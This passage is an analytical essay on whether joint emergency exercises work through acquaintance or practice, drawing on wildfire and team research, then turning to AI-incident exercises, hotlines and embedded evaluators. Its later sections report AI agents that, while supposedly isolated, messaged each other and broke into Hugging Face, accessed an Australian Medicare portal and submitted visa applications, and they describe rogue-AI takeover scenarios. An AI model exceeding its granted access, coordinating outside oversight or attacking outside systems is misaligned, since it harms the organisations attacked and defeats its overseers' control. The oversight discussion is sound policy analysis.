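Minneapolis is harder to explain. More than five years passed between the Mount Weather course and the bridge collapse. If a fifth of the 80 officials had left their jobs each year, fewer than one pair in ten would still have had both members in place, yet the main agencies credited their success to relationships. Perhaps senior officials in Minneapolis changed jobs less often than that. The agencies had also handled smaller incidents together in the meantime, which would have introduced newcomers. If so, the course started a network that everyday work then maintained.

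Real turnover is unlikely to be so regular. Managers in Iran told Farahmandnia and colleagues that frequent changes of leadership were a serious obstacle to exercises. One said that all managers, including emergency managers, are replaced whenever the government changes. The interviews do not give a rate, but they show that the assumption that people leave independently can be wrong. If both members of a pair always left together, 51% of pairs would survive three years at the middle rate instead of 26%. But an agency would then lose its relationships all at once, and if a disaster happened the following month, almost nobody there would have exercised together.

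The calculation also doesn't account for departures that do no harm or for people who stay in their jobs but lose touch. A coordinator who moves from the hospital to the county health department may become more useful to her old contacts. Someone who met a counterpart for one day four years ago may not remember his name, but the pair still appears as intact in the table.

### Organisations stay longer than people

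A relationship between organisations can outlast the people who began it, provided the organisations themselves are still involved. In *The Core and Periphery of Emergency Management Networks*, Robinson, Eller and colleagues (2013) examined how organisations' involvement changed over about a decade in two communities that had taken in large numbers of evacuees, Brazos County in Texas and the area around Shreveport in Louisiana. They listed the organisations that appeared in news reports about evacuations and those named in the communities' official emergency plans.

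Researchers found a stable core of organisations, mostly government bodies, and a periphery of mostly non-governmental organisations that changed quickly. Organisers who bring together the police, the fire service and the county for an exercise can therefore count on the same organisations being there years later. A church that sheltered evacuees after one hurricane may have no part in the next, and someone will then have to get to know the staff of whichever church takes over.

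How stable a network looked depended on the source. Plans name the organisations with official duties, and a plan will still list "fire service" after every officer has retired, so plans make a network look more stable than the relationships within it are. Newspapers make a network look less stable than it is, because a charity that worked through two hurricanes but appeared in coverage of only the first would seem to have dropped out. Neither source records who knew whom, so Robinson and colleagues can show how long organisations stayed involved but not how long their relationships lasted.

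### What organisers can change

An organiser who wants an exercise to create useful ties can start by inviting agencies that would need each other in an emergency but have never met. People who already know each other will probably come anyway. Membership changes faster outside government, so the list of charities and churches needs checking more often than the list of public agencies.

In the Swedish exercises, putting several services on the same site wasn't enough to get them to work together. Organisers can form teams from more than one service, choose a simpler scenario, and give each team a task its members can only finish together. They may need to teach some skills first. For example, the officers on the ferry might have helped carry the injured if a paramedic had spent ten minutes showing them how. Participants in Sweden also wanted more time for joint discussion afterwards, and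 some thought it would have taught them more about how the other services work.

Planning an exercise gives people more contact with other agencies than taking part in it does, but only a few people plan. An agency that sends the same planner every time loses most of its contacts when she leaves. It could give the job to a different person each year, or send two people, but the planning team would then have less experience and its members would have less time to get to know each other well.

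The number of ties that survive depends heavily on how often exercises are repeated. Suppose that each exercise creates 20 new ties, that a fifth of post-holders leave each year, and that a tie is lost when either person leaves. With an exercise every year, the number of surviving ties settles at about 36 just before each new exercise. With one every three years, it settles at about 7. Tripling the number of exercises therefore leaves about five times as many ties. This example is optimistic about annual exercises because some participants would already know each other, so fewer new ties would form, though meeting again would help them stay in touch. Annual full-scale exercises are too expensive for most agencies, so a short tabletop exercise every year is probably more realistic.

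Handing over contacts to successors may be the cheapest way to preserve more ties. One of the Iranian managers said that sudden dismissals prevent people from passing on their documents and experience to their successors. Documents alone wouldn't preserve a tie, since a successor who inherits a list of phone numbers is still a stranger to everyone on it. But if an outgoing coordinator spends a morning introducing her successor to her contacts, the ties between their posts may survive. If half of all leavers did this successfully, a turnover rate of 20% would have the same effect on ties as one of 10%, and 53% of pairs would be intact after three years instead of 26%.

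### Mapping missing ties in Oregon

Oregon has begun to look for missing ties before a disaster. An earthquake off its coast could bring down bridges and cut off communities, some for months. Planners have divided the state into 31 "islands", areas whose residents might have to manage without outside help. In 2023 the legislature provided $10 million in grants for local "resilience hubs" (buildings where people can gather and get supplies) and for the networks of organisations that support them.

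*Oregon Resilience Hubs and Networks* (Gray, Machiela and colleagues, 2025) describes how state and federal planners, with researchers from the Naval Postgraduate School, made a network map from the successful grant applications. Each applicant had named the organisations it worked with. The planners drew these partnerships as ties and coloured each organisation by the service it could provide, such as health, food or shelter. Many grant recipients had no ties to anyone else on the map, and others had ties only to organisations that provided one kind of service. One recipient in south-west Oregon had four partners, all specialising in health, so it had nobody to ask for food or water.

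A second group of planners called sheriffs' offices, emergency managers and amateur radio volunteers to find out who could still reach whom if the mobile network and the internet failed. Again, many would be cut off. Here the problem is fairly simple to fix, because the volunteers' radios have a much longer range and the planners can introduce each sheriff's office to volunteers in its own county.

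The accuracy of the map of grant recipients depends on what applicants reported. Officials took existing ties into account when they chose whom to fund, so applicants had a reason to list every partner they could think of. Others may have left out people they knew well because the form didn't seem to ask for them. For example, an organisation that listed no ties might have a director who has lunch with the fire chief every week.

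Gray and colleagues want field staff to fill the gaps by introducing organisations to each other and arranging contracts in advance, for example with a shop that would deliver building materials after an earthquake. They also plan to include the hubs in state exercises, and suggest using the map to maintain relationships when members change. They call exercises "instrumental" in forming the ties that responders rely on, but do not test this. They could test it with the map, which records who was connected before the exercises began. The planners could send some of the isolated organisations to an exercise in the first year and the others in the second, and redraw the map in between.

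## Whether familiarity improves the response, and how to tell it from practice

Oregon's planners could use their map to find out whether exercises create ties, but not whether those ties would help after an earthquake. To learn that, researchers have to compare how well acquaintances work together in real emergencies with how well strangers do.

Nowell and Steelman (2015), in *Communication under Fire*, made this comparison for three large wildfires in the western United States. All three started on Forest Service land near houses, and each brought together a visiting team of the highest grade, the local forest's leaders and other agencies. For each pair of responders, the researchers considered how well the two had known each other before the fire (which they call relational embeddedness), whether the two belonged to the same kind of organisation, such as a forest district or local government,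 and whether they had similar functions, such as fire management or utilities. The researchers then related these factors to how often the two communicated during the fire and how much trouble they had doing so.

Familiarity predicted communication better than shared roles did, and it also went with fewer problems. The Northwest Fire Science Consortium's *Communication Under Fire* (2016), a summary for fire managers, describes how the two influences combined:

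| | Knew each other before the fire | Did not know each other |
|---|---|---|
| Similar role or organisation | Fewest problems | Most problems |
| Different role and organisation | In between | In between |

Acquaintances with similar roles thus had fewer problems than other acquaintances, while strangers with similar roles had more problems than other strangers. The Consortium ranks the groups but does not give the size of the differences, so the gap among strangers may be small or large.

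The Consortium suggests that people with similar roles assume they understand each other. Imagine that a local fire chief and a visiting operations chief agree to "protect the houses" on a certain road. The local chief means that an engine will stay in every driveway, while the visitor means that crews will clear the brush, set up sprinklers and leave. A power company manager would probably have asked what the phrase meant, but two fire officers may not ask unless they have worked together and know that they protect houses differently.

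This finding bears directly on the dispute between the relationships view and the plans-and-roles view, because strangers with similar roles had more trouble than strangers with different ones. If a stranger who has learned the same job were nearly as good as an acquaintance, those with similar roles should have had less trouble. The finding also poses a problem for the theory of swift trust, because people's expectations of a role may have caused the trouble here.

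A defender of the plans-and-roles view can reasonably reply that having similar roles is different from having practised working together. A sheriff and a liaison officer may have rehearsed dealing with each other several times despite their different roles, while two fire chiefs may never have rehearsed anything jointly. The researchers compared kinds of role, so their result can't show how well two strangers communicate when both have practised the same plan.

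People with similar roles may also have harder things to discuss. Two fire chiefs may want the same crews, while a fire chief and a power company manager may only need to agree on when to switch off a line. Acquaintances with similar roles presumably had equally hard conversations, yet they reported the fewest problems. If difficulty is the explanation, knowing each other must have helped them deal with it.

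The Consortium concludes that building relationships before the fire season can reduce problems. It also advises strangers to communicate clearly and not to assume that a colleague in the same line of work shares their approach. An exercise could teach those habits without creating lasting acquaintances. The study gives organisers a reason to address the problem between strangers in the same profession, but it doesn't show whether introductions or better habits would solve it.

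### Working with the right people

*Choose your collaborators wisely* examines whether good communication helped people do their jobs during the Fort McMurray and Västmanland fires. Responders reported in a questionnaire whom they had worked with and how effective they had been at their tasks. The researchers combined the network of people with one showing which tasks depended on each other, and looked for small patterns in the combined network that went with higher effectiveness.

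In the invented flood, if Ana, the fire chief, and Ben, the sheriff, work together on the evacuation, a tie connects two people on the same task. If Dev, who runs the charity's shelters, also arranges the buses that take people there, one person covers two tasks that depend on each other. In the actual fires, effectiveness was higher where either pattern occurred, but the number of people someone worked with made no difference. If Ben worked with five more people who were all answering questions from the press, the study would give no reason to expect a better evacuation.

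For people who had no earlier working relationships, however, effectiveness rose only if several people worked together across several interdependent tasks. In the flood, Ana and Ben might both have to help with the shelters as well as coordinate the evacuation, so that each could see how a change to one task affected the other task.

This is probably the best evidence that earlier relationships affect how well people do their jobs, but it supports a narrower claim than emergency managers usually make. People who already knew each other could apparently manage with simpler forms of cooperation. However, the same pattern appeared among people with no recent experience of disasters, and where the chain of command was unclear. Recent experience is a kind of practice, and a plan is supposed to provide a clear chain of command, so relationships, practice and plans may partly substitute for each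 other. Alternatively, the three conditions may often have occurred together, as they easily could have in Sweden's improvised headquarters, and only one or two of them may have mattered.

The responders rated their own effectiveness, so cheerful people might have both remembered more collaborators and rated themselves higher. Cheerfulness is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the people with the most ties did not rate themselves as most effective. However, people who talked to others on the same task may simply have felt better informed.

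Together, the two studies suggest that introductions may matter most between strangers who will share a task and have similar jobs, since they may be the most likely to misunderstand each other.

### What else could explain the difference

Agencies that take preparedness seriously tend to do many useful things at once. Suppose that half of a country's counties employ a full-time emergency manager. Of these counties, 80% hold joint exercises and 70% respond well to their next flood. Of the others, 20% hold joint exercises and 30% respond well. Suppose also that the exercises have no effect. Then 62% of the counties that hold exercises will still respond well, compared with 38% of those that don't, because most of the counties that hold exercises have a full-time manager. A researcher who knew about the managers could adjust for them, but adjusting for an energetic sheriff would be much harder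 because no database records how energetic sheriffs are.

In a comparison of a Canadian and a Swedish fire, the Canadians rated themselves higher than the Swedes on making contact with the right people, agreeing on goals, sharing information and coordinating their work. They had started with about twice as many earlier ties, which is consistent with the relationships view, but they also had a permanent operations centre, established procedures and a single chain of command. With only two fires, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered.

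Comparing people who attended a joint exercise with similar people who didn't would deal with some of these differences, but it wouldn't separate the effect of acquaintance from the effect of practice. The Manchester survey had this limitation. Hu, Sadiq and Kapucu (2022), in *Multiplexity in Conceptualizing Network Effectiveness in Emergency Management*, recommend that researchers assessing a response network identify the different types of relationship in it and how they interact. In practice, this means asking people separately whether they knew a colleague socially, whether they had planned together and whether they had worked together in an emergency.

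The results of a response are also hard to measure. After 21 wildfires in 2013, the visiting teams rated the response higher than the counties and host agencies did. Nowell, Steelman and McCaffrey also report in *Relational Risk Assessment and Management* that people who thought one part of the response had gone badly tended to give lower ratings to all the others. A sheriff who is angry about a road closure may therefore give the visiting team a lower rating for communication. Opinions about the same fire differed so much that the researchers questioned whether it makes sense to give a whole network a single score.

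Acquaintance could also distort ratings. Someone who likes a colleague may overlook a late phone call that she would have reported as a problem if it came from a stranger. This could make familiar pairs look better in the study of the three wildfires even if they made as many mistakes as strangers did. It's a less convincing explanation for the difference between the two groups of strangers, since people in both groups were rating someone they didn't know.

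The same survey of 21 fires offers some support for the plans-and-roles view. Ratings were highest for fighting the fire, dealing with other agencies and informing the public, and lowest for sharing costs, sheltering people, and evacuating neighbourhoods and letting residents return. Nowell and colleagues point out that the response generally did better on tasks where people use the Incident Command System and the visiting team has formal control. But visiting teams also do those tasks at almost every fire, so their experience could explain the difference just as well.

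Researchers seldom know who knew whom before the emergency. Faas and colleagues note that most studies of response networks began after the event. These include an earlier study of the Swedish fire, which surveyed 129 people and deliberately left out the firefighters working on the fire. If people who worked well together remember being closer beforehand than they were, familiarity will look more useful than it is.

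Asking people beforehand avoids this but takes a lot of work. Before the 2013 season, the American team identified 2,554 posts in counties and forests at risk and received 1,236 replies. The survey asked about both involvement in preparedness and relationships, so such data could help separate the two. The researchers would also need to know which plans each person had practised, and with whom.

### A comparison that would separate them

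To tell familiarity from practice, researchers need four groups of responders: strangers who haven't rehearsed, acquaintances who haven't rehearsed, strangers who have rehearsed, and acquaintances who have rehearsed. Suppose that each group consists of pairs of police and fire commanders, and that an observer times how long each pair takes to agree on a safe way into a bombed building. The table gives three sets of invented results, in minutes:

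| | Strangers, not rehearsed | Acquaintances, not rehearsed | Strangers, rehearsed | Acquaintances, rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If relationships do most of the work | 40 | 18 | 38 | 16 |
| If practice does most of the work | 40 | 38 | 18 | 16 |
| If each strengthens the other | 40 | 34 | 28 | 16 |

In the first row, acquaintance saves 22 minutes and rehearsal saves 2. In the second row, these figures are reversed. In the third, acquaintance alone saves 6 minutes and rehearsal alone saves 12, but pairs with both save 24, which is 6 more than the separate savings combined. This might happen if a rehearsed pair who know each other can safely skip parts of the procedure.

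The first and last columns are the same in all three rows, so a study that compares agencies that have held joint exercises with agencies that have done nothing will find a difference of 24 minutes in every case. This shows that something about the exercises works, but not what. The two middle groups would help identify it, but studies of exercises usually leave them out.

An agency could create the middle groups on purpose by assigning commanders to the four groups by lot. One group would have several meals with their counterparts but no training. They would talk about work, so this wouldn't perfectly separate familiarity from practice. Another group would practise the plan with commanders from a different region, who would then go home. A third would practise with their own counterparts, and the last would have neither meals nor training until the study was over. Some months later, all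 four groups would face an unannounced simulation, and the observer would not know who was in which group.

The main difficulty is getting enough people. If times typically vary by about 15 minutes from pair to pair, an 80% chance of detecting a 6-minute difference between two groups requires roughly 100 pairs in each. Detecting that acquaintance and rehearsal strengthen each other by 6 minutes requires about 200 pairs in each of four groups, or 800 altogether. With 20 pairs per group, which a large region might manage, researchers could probably detect only differences of about 13 minutes or more. That would still be enough to tell the first two rows of the table apart.

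Real emergencies already include people who belong in the middle groups. Visiting fire commanders have practised their roles for decades but may know nobody in the county. Local politicians often know the other responders but have little practice. A sheriff may have known the mayor for years, for example, but Nowell and colleagues found that many municipal and county managers, elected officials and groups that evacuate animals had no experience of the Incident Command System. Researchers could compare how well the sheriff works with the mayor and with a visiting commander, but those two need different things from the sheriff. It would be better to compare two people in the same post, such as two public information officers.

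### Evidence from other kinds of teams

Researchers outside emergency management have come closer to separating familiarity from practice. In a 2009 paper, Robert Huckman, Bradley Staats and David Upton used the records of an Indian software company whose teams changed from project to project. They measured team familiarity as the average number of times members had worked together before, and role experience as the years members had spent in their current kind of role. Both were associated with better performance, but members' total years at the company were not consistently associated with it.

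This suggests that familiarity and practice in a role can each help, and that neither is just a sign of long service. It doesn't separate the effect of knowing colleagues socially from that of practising with them, because the programmers had become familiar by working together. A months-long project also gives people far more shared experience than a one-day exercise.

Managers don't choose teams at random either. In research on UK legal services between 2002 and 2005, described by HEC Paris, firms short of resources tended to use teams whose members already knew each other. When only certain people were busy, their colleagues had to work with someone new. A comparison of familiar and unfamiliar teams may therefore partly reflect how busy the firm was or the kind of work the client wanted.

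A laboratory experiment can avoid this problem. In a 1996 study by Richard Moreland, Linda Argote and Ranjani Krishnan, students learned to assemble a radio and later did it again in small groups. Some learned the task with the people they would later work with, some learned it alone, some learned it alone and then did a short team-building exercise with their future group, and some learned it in one group but were then moved to another. Groups whose members had trained together did best, and the other three kinds did about equally well.

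The last two sets are the most relevant to the dispute about emergency exercises. The students who did the team-building exercise had learned the task and met their partners, as the simplest version of the relationships view would recommend. The students who changed groups had practised the task in a team, which on the plans-and-roles view should have been nearly as good as staying together. Neither set did as well as the students who trained together and stayed together. The researchers' explanation was that people who learn a task together find out who is good at which part of it, and this knowledge is useful only with those particular people. If the same is true of responders, a hospital coordinator gains most by rehearsing with the fire officer who will respond to the real emergency.

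The results from students building radios are limited evidence about emergency responders. The team-building exercise was short, so it provides little evidence about colleagues who have known each other socially for ten years. The students also had no fixed roles, unlike responders in a command system.

Airline pilots have fixed roles, and airlines train them so that any captain can fly with any first officer. In 1986 Clayton Foushee and colleagues at NASA studied fatigue by testing 20 crews in a flight simulator, where each had to deal with an unexpected mechanical fault. Half of the crews had just finished three days of flying, and the other half had been off duty for at least three days. An expert observer rated the tired crews' performance higher, and those crews also communicated more. After further analysis, the researchers concluded that the tired crews did better mainly because their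 members had recently flown together.

This is closer to an emergency than software or radios, and an observer, rather than the crews, gave the rating. The result suggests that recent work with a particular colleague can help even people who have practised standard roles thoroughly. But the tired crews had also spent the previous three days flying while the others were at home, so their individual skills may have been fresher. Each half had only ten crews. Two pilots also share an employer and an aim, while a sheriff and a forest supervisor may disagree about whose property to save first.

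In all three cases, the familiarity that seemed to help came from doing the job together. This fits the finding from the Canadian and Swedish fires that ties mattered when they connected people working on the same task. The evidence supports joint practice among future partners more than it supports either socialising or solitary training, though nobody has yet tested this with agencies that respond to disasters.

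### When familiarity does harm

People who work well together may stop listening to anyone else. In 1982 the management researcher Ralph Katz reported on 50 research and development teams in an American company. Teams whose members had worked together longest, for about five years or more, tended to perform worse than teams whose members had worked together for a moderate time, and they also communicated less with people outside the team. Emergency managers who meet a few times a year are unlikely to become so isolated, but those who have run a county's response together for a decade might.

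The pressure of a disaster could make this worse. If agencies behave like the law firms that were short of resources, they will turn to familiar partners when they are most stretched, which may be when they most need an unfamiliar one. A county that always calls the same charity for shelter may not find out that a newer one has more beds.

Acquaintances can also share a mistaken assumption. A fire chief and a sheriff who have handled five floods together may both assume that the river will rise slowly, and neither will ask the other to check. Afterwards, they would probably report that they had communicated well. A survey about communication problems only records problems that people noticed, so it may miss this harm almost entirely. Nowell and colleagues followed incident commanders and liaison officers at work and found that past experience strongly shaped how they understood the people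 around them. They warn that such experience can create blind spots in a new situation.

People who know each other may still get on badly. Nowell and colleagues interviewed 24 experienced fire managers and compiled 12 social warning signs, including turf battles and a history of bad relations. Managers met such relationship problems less often than political pressure, but found them among the hardest to deal with. In the survey after the 2013 fires, ratings for every part of the response were lower where warning signs were present. Studies that measure only how well two people knew each other put old friends and old enemies in the same group, which could hide both the benefit of good relationships and the damage from bad ones.

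A close-knit group may disadvantage newcomers most. In one study of a firefighting team, veterans based their claims to expertise on personal experience, while newer members relied on technical knowledge from their training, and each group dismissed what the other knew. A new hospital coordinator may have practised the current evacuation plan more recently than anyone else, but if her colleagues ring her predecessor because they trust him, they will get the old plan.

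## Joint exercises between AI developers, researchers and governments

AI developers and governments have only recently begun to rehearse emergencies together. On 13 June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on security incidents involving AI. More than 50 people spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, working through how they would share information and act together. CISA named 13 participating companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and five other government bodies, including the FBI. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), officials from other countries also took part.

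The exercise could introduce its fifty participants to each other, but four hours can't have given many of them time to get to know one another. If each participant had spent the whole time talking to the others one at a time, each conversation would have lasted less than five minutes. As with disaster exercises, the planners probably had more contact with each other than the players did. Relationships were part of the aim, since CISA wanted the planning effort to build an "operational community" of AI companies, security firms and the owners of critical infrastructure.

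Later that year Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI systems, hosted a second exercise at its San Francisco headquarters. CISA used the lessons from both exercises in a playbook on handling AI security incidents, which it published in January 2025. No government appears to have published an account of a comparable exercise with AI developers since then, though governments may have held some in private.

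AI companies also hold their own exercises. In October 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and others were privately working through catastrophe scenarios. These include a rogue AI that disrupts banking, the internet, power or water, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the report, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. An OpenAI spokesperson said its "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". None of the reports mentions officials taking part, and staff can't get to know government officials through an exercise held inside one company.

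| Exercise | Participants | Scenario | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, Virginia, June 2024 | More than 50, from government and companies | A security incident involving an AI system (details withheld) | Lessons used in the 2025 playbook |
| CISA, San Francisco, later in 2024 | More than 90, from government and companies | An AI security incident | Lessons used in the 2025 playbook |
| Inside AI companies, reported in October 2026 | Company staff, as far as is known | Rogue or misused AI disrupts essential services | None |

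CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims of the two 2024 exercises as finding opportunities to share information, protocols for contact between government and companies, and areas where they could work together. These aims mostly concern improving plans rather than building relationships. No published report shows anyone using a contact made in these exercises during a later incident. Some participants may have done so, since a security manager who calls someone she met at an exercise has little reason to publish it.

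### Two incidents in 2026

Both incidents involved AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

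Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

Hugging Face needed to reach whoever controlled the agents, and OpenAI needed to reach whomever its agents had attacked. Knowing someone at OpenAI would help Hugging Face's security staff only if they suspected OpenAI or called everyone they knew to ask. The dates show when each company discovered or announced something, but not when their staff first spoke or whether either company had trouble finding the other's contact details.

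The second incident took much longer to come out. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, between one and three months later. It reported the incident to the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after learning of it.

These dates are not evidence that a missing contact caused the second delay. A company that knows nobody in Canberra can still write to the government's public address for cyber incidents. OpenAI may have wanted to establish what the agents had done first, its lawyers may have wanted to review the report, or its managers may have put off giving bad news. If OpenAI chose to wait for a reason like these, it would have waited even if it had known whom to call.

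American officials seem to think that companies report problems late because they are unwilling to report them sooner. In October President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its four leaders told AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, is to build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The system relies on plans and roles, since a company can use it without knowing anybody in the government. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it's unclear what would happen to a company that reported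 late.

### How far the comparison with disasters holds

The strongest similarity is that AI incidents are new and the plans for them cover little. If acquaintance matters most where the plan gives no guidance, as supporters of the relationships view argue, it should matter a good deal here. The number of developers is also small. Only six companies signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety in September 2026. Six companies and six government agencies form 66 pairs, compared with 60,378 in Quarantelli's Canadian plant fire. A few well-planned meetings could introduce all twelve organizations to one another.

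This count leaves out the organisations that an incident affects. An agent with internet access can reach almost anyone who has a website. CISA's list for the June 2024 exercise named OpenAI but not Hugging Face, though it also mentioned other, unnamed technology firms. Nobody planning an exercise in Virginia in 2024 had an obvious reason to invite the operators of an Australian health portal. AI incidents fit the emergent-network view rather well in this respect, because a developer can't know in advance whom it will have to warn. The developer may do better to get to know a few bridging actors, such as national cybersecurity agencies, which already deal with the hospitals, banks and ministries in their own countries.

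Conflicting interests are a more serious problem for the comparison. AI companies compete for customers, and a government that receives a report of an incident may use it against the company that sent it. Two fire services may argue over money or command, but they aren't commercial rivals and can't shut each other down. According to Tom's Hardware, the AI companies' private exercises cover how to educate Congress after a major incident. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* adds that the companies want to influence the laws that might follow. An official invited to such an exercise would therefore be lobbied while practising a response.

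Knowing a regulator well could make an AI company less open with it. A developer that expects the regulator to react badly to a half-understood breach may decide to find out more before calling. The duty officer in Manchester similarly said he had held information back for fear of how the other services would react. But if the developer's staff have learned in an exercise that the regulator responds calmly to early and incomplete reports, they may call sooner. Researchers haven't tested either possibility with AI companies.

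Secrecy limits what people can learn about each other in an exercise. CISA didn't disclose the scenario of its June 2024 exercise, which Axios describes as standard practice. A developer is also unlikely to describe the weaknesses of an unreleased model in front of its competitors. Organisers can avoid this problem by inventing a company and a model, but participants then learn less about what their real counterparts can do. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the government's strategy as "ad-hoc".

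Contacts may not last long either, since people leave their posts here as they do in emergency management. In mid-October Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was due to help run the task force's working group on the accord. By 20 November, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump had replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technology outages. Anyone who had got to know the director in those weeks would have had to start again with a successor.

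Organisers also have no long record of real AI incidents to learn from. Wildfire researchers could study 21 large fires from a single season, but only a handful of AI incidents have public timelines, and nobody seems to have recorded which of the people involved already knew each other. Organisers therefore can't tell which tasks developers and officials will have to share, which makes it hard to decide whom to introduce to whom. A security engineer who traces rogue agents probably needs to know her counterparts at other companies more than a policy director needs to know an official, but this is a guess.

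### The US–China channel

Governments also need to be able to contact each other. If one country's AI agents break into another's power stations, the second country may take it for a deliberate attack. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that China and the United States agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

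The details were still missing when Trump and Xi prepared to meet again in mid-November. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would sit at each end. After returning from that meeting, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would be or when they would apply.

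The people at each end of a hotline between China and the United States may matter more than those on an ordinary emergency line. An article in Lawfare describes a scenario in which China learns that an AI system built in a third country has started accumulating money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The two governments might then have only minutes to act together. A hotline connects the call to the right desk, but the person who answers still has to decide whether to believe the caller. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, doubts that either government currently has a way to assure the other that such an incident isn't an attack. An official who has met the caller several times might find the assurance easier to accept, though she might also reason that a government planning to deceive her would choose someone she knows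 to make the call.

The hotlines between the United States and China show the limits of both hotlines and acquaintance. The countries' leaders have had one since 1998, and their armed forces since 2008. China suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the countries agreed to reopen it, but according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, little contact followed. Even officers who knew each other well could have been ordered not to answer. On 2 and 3 November 2026, defence officials from the two countries held the first meeting of a working group on preventing crises and communicating during them, so military contacts at least have begun to recover.

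Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum modelled on the one where the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, likewise want the two governments to get used to talking before they have to. Joint tabletop exercises could be part of this, since officials from countries with strained relations have found pandemic exercises useful. A more modest start would be a monthly test call between staff on each side, which would show whether somebody answers and let the same few people gradually get to know each other.

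### Embedded evaluators and independent oversight

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. An embedded evaluator would work with the company's staff every day, so they would probably get to know each other far better than people who meet at a four-hour tabletop exercise. When AI agents misbehave, the evaluator might already know which engineer to ask and whom to tell outside the company.

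The White House accord is a separate promise. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. A Czech news report of 4 December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), says they promised to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also wanted an independent committee to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027. Auditors can work through occasional visits, so these deadlines don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI has embedded anyone.

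Close relationships between evaluators and developers create a risk that hardly arises between a fire service and a hospital, because an evaluator's job is to find fault with people she knows well. She may accept an explanation that she would have questioned from a stranger, or avoid a finding that would delay a colleague's project. She may also hope to work for the company one day. This can happen without bad faith, and she may sincerely believe that she is as strict as ever. Officials who attend exercises with developers face a milder version of the same problem.

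Supporters of closer contact can reply that distance also has disadvantages. An outsider who knows nobody in the company may not learn which questions to ask. Without records from inside OpenAI, METR could hardly have reconstructed what 1,200 agents had done. Supporters can also argue that rules would limit the danger of close contact. A government could let one group of officials exercise with developers and take their emergency calls, while another group that stays out of the exercises decides on penalties. The Super Intelligence Force doesn't yet seem to have separated these roles, since the leaders who warned companies about late reports are also responsible for the system that will receive the reports.

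Companies could also replace evaluators after a fixed term, though this would lose some of the knowledge that makes embedding worthwhile. Suppose a new evaluator needs three months to learn who in the company knows what. That is a quarter of a one-year term but only an eighth of a two-year term, although the longer term also gives her twice as long to become friends with the staff.

An easier step would be for a company to publish who its evaluators are, who pays them and how long they have been there. CISA did something similar when it named most of the organisations at its first exercise without revealing the scenario. Outsiders could then at least check whether evaluators who stay longer report fewer problems, but they would still have to work out whether those evaluators had become more lenient or the company had become safer.
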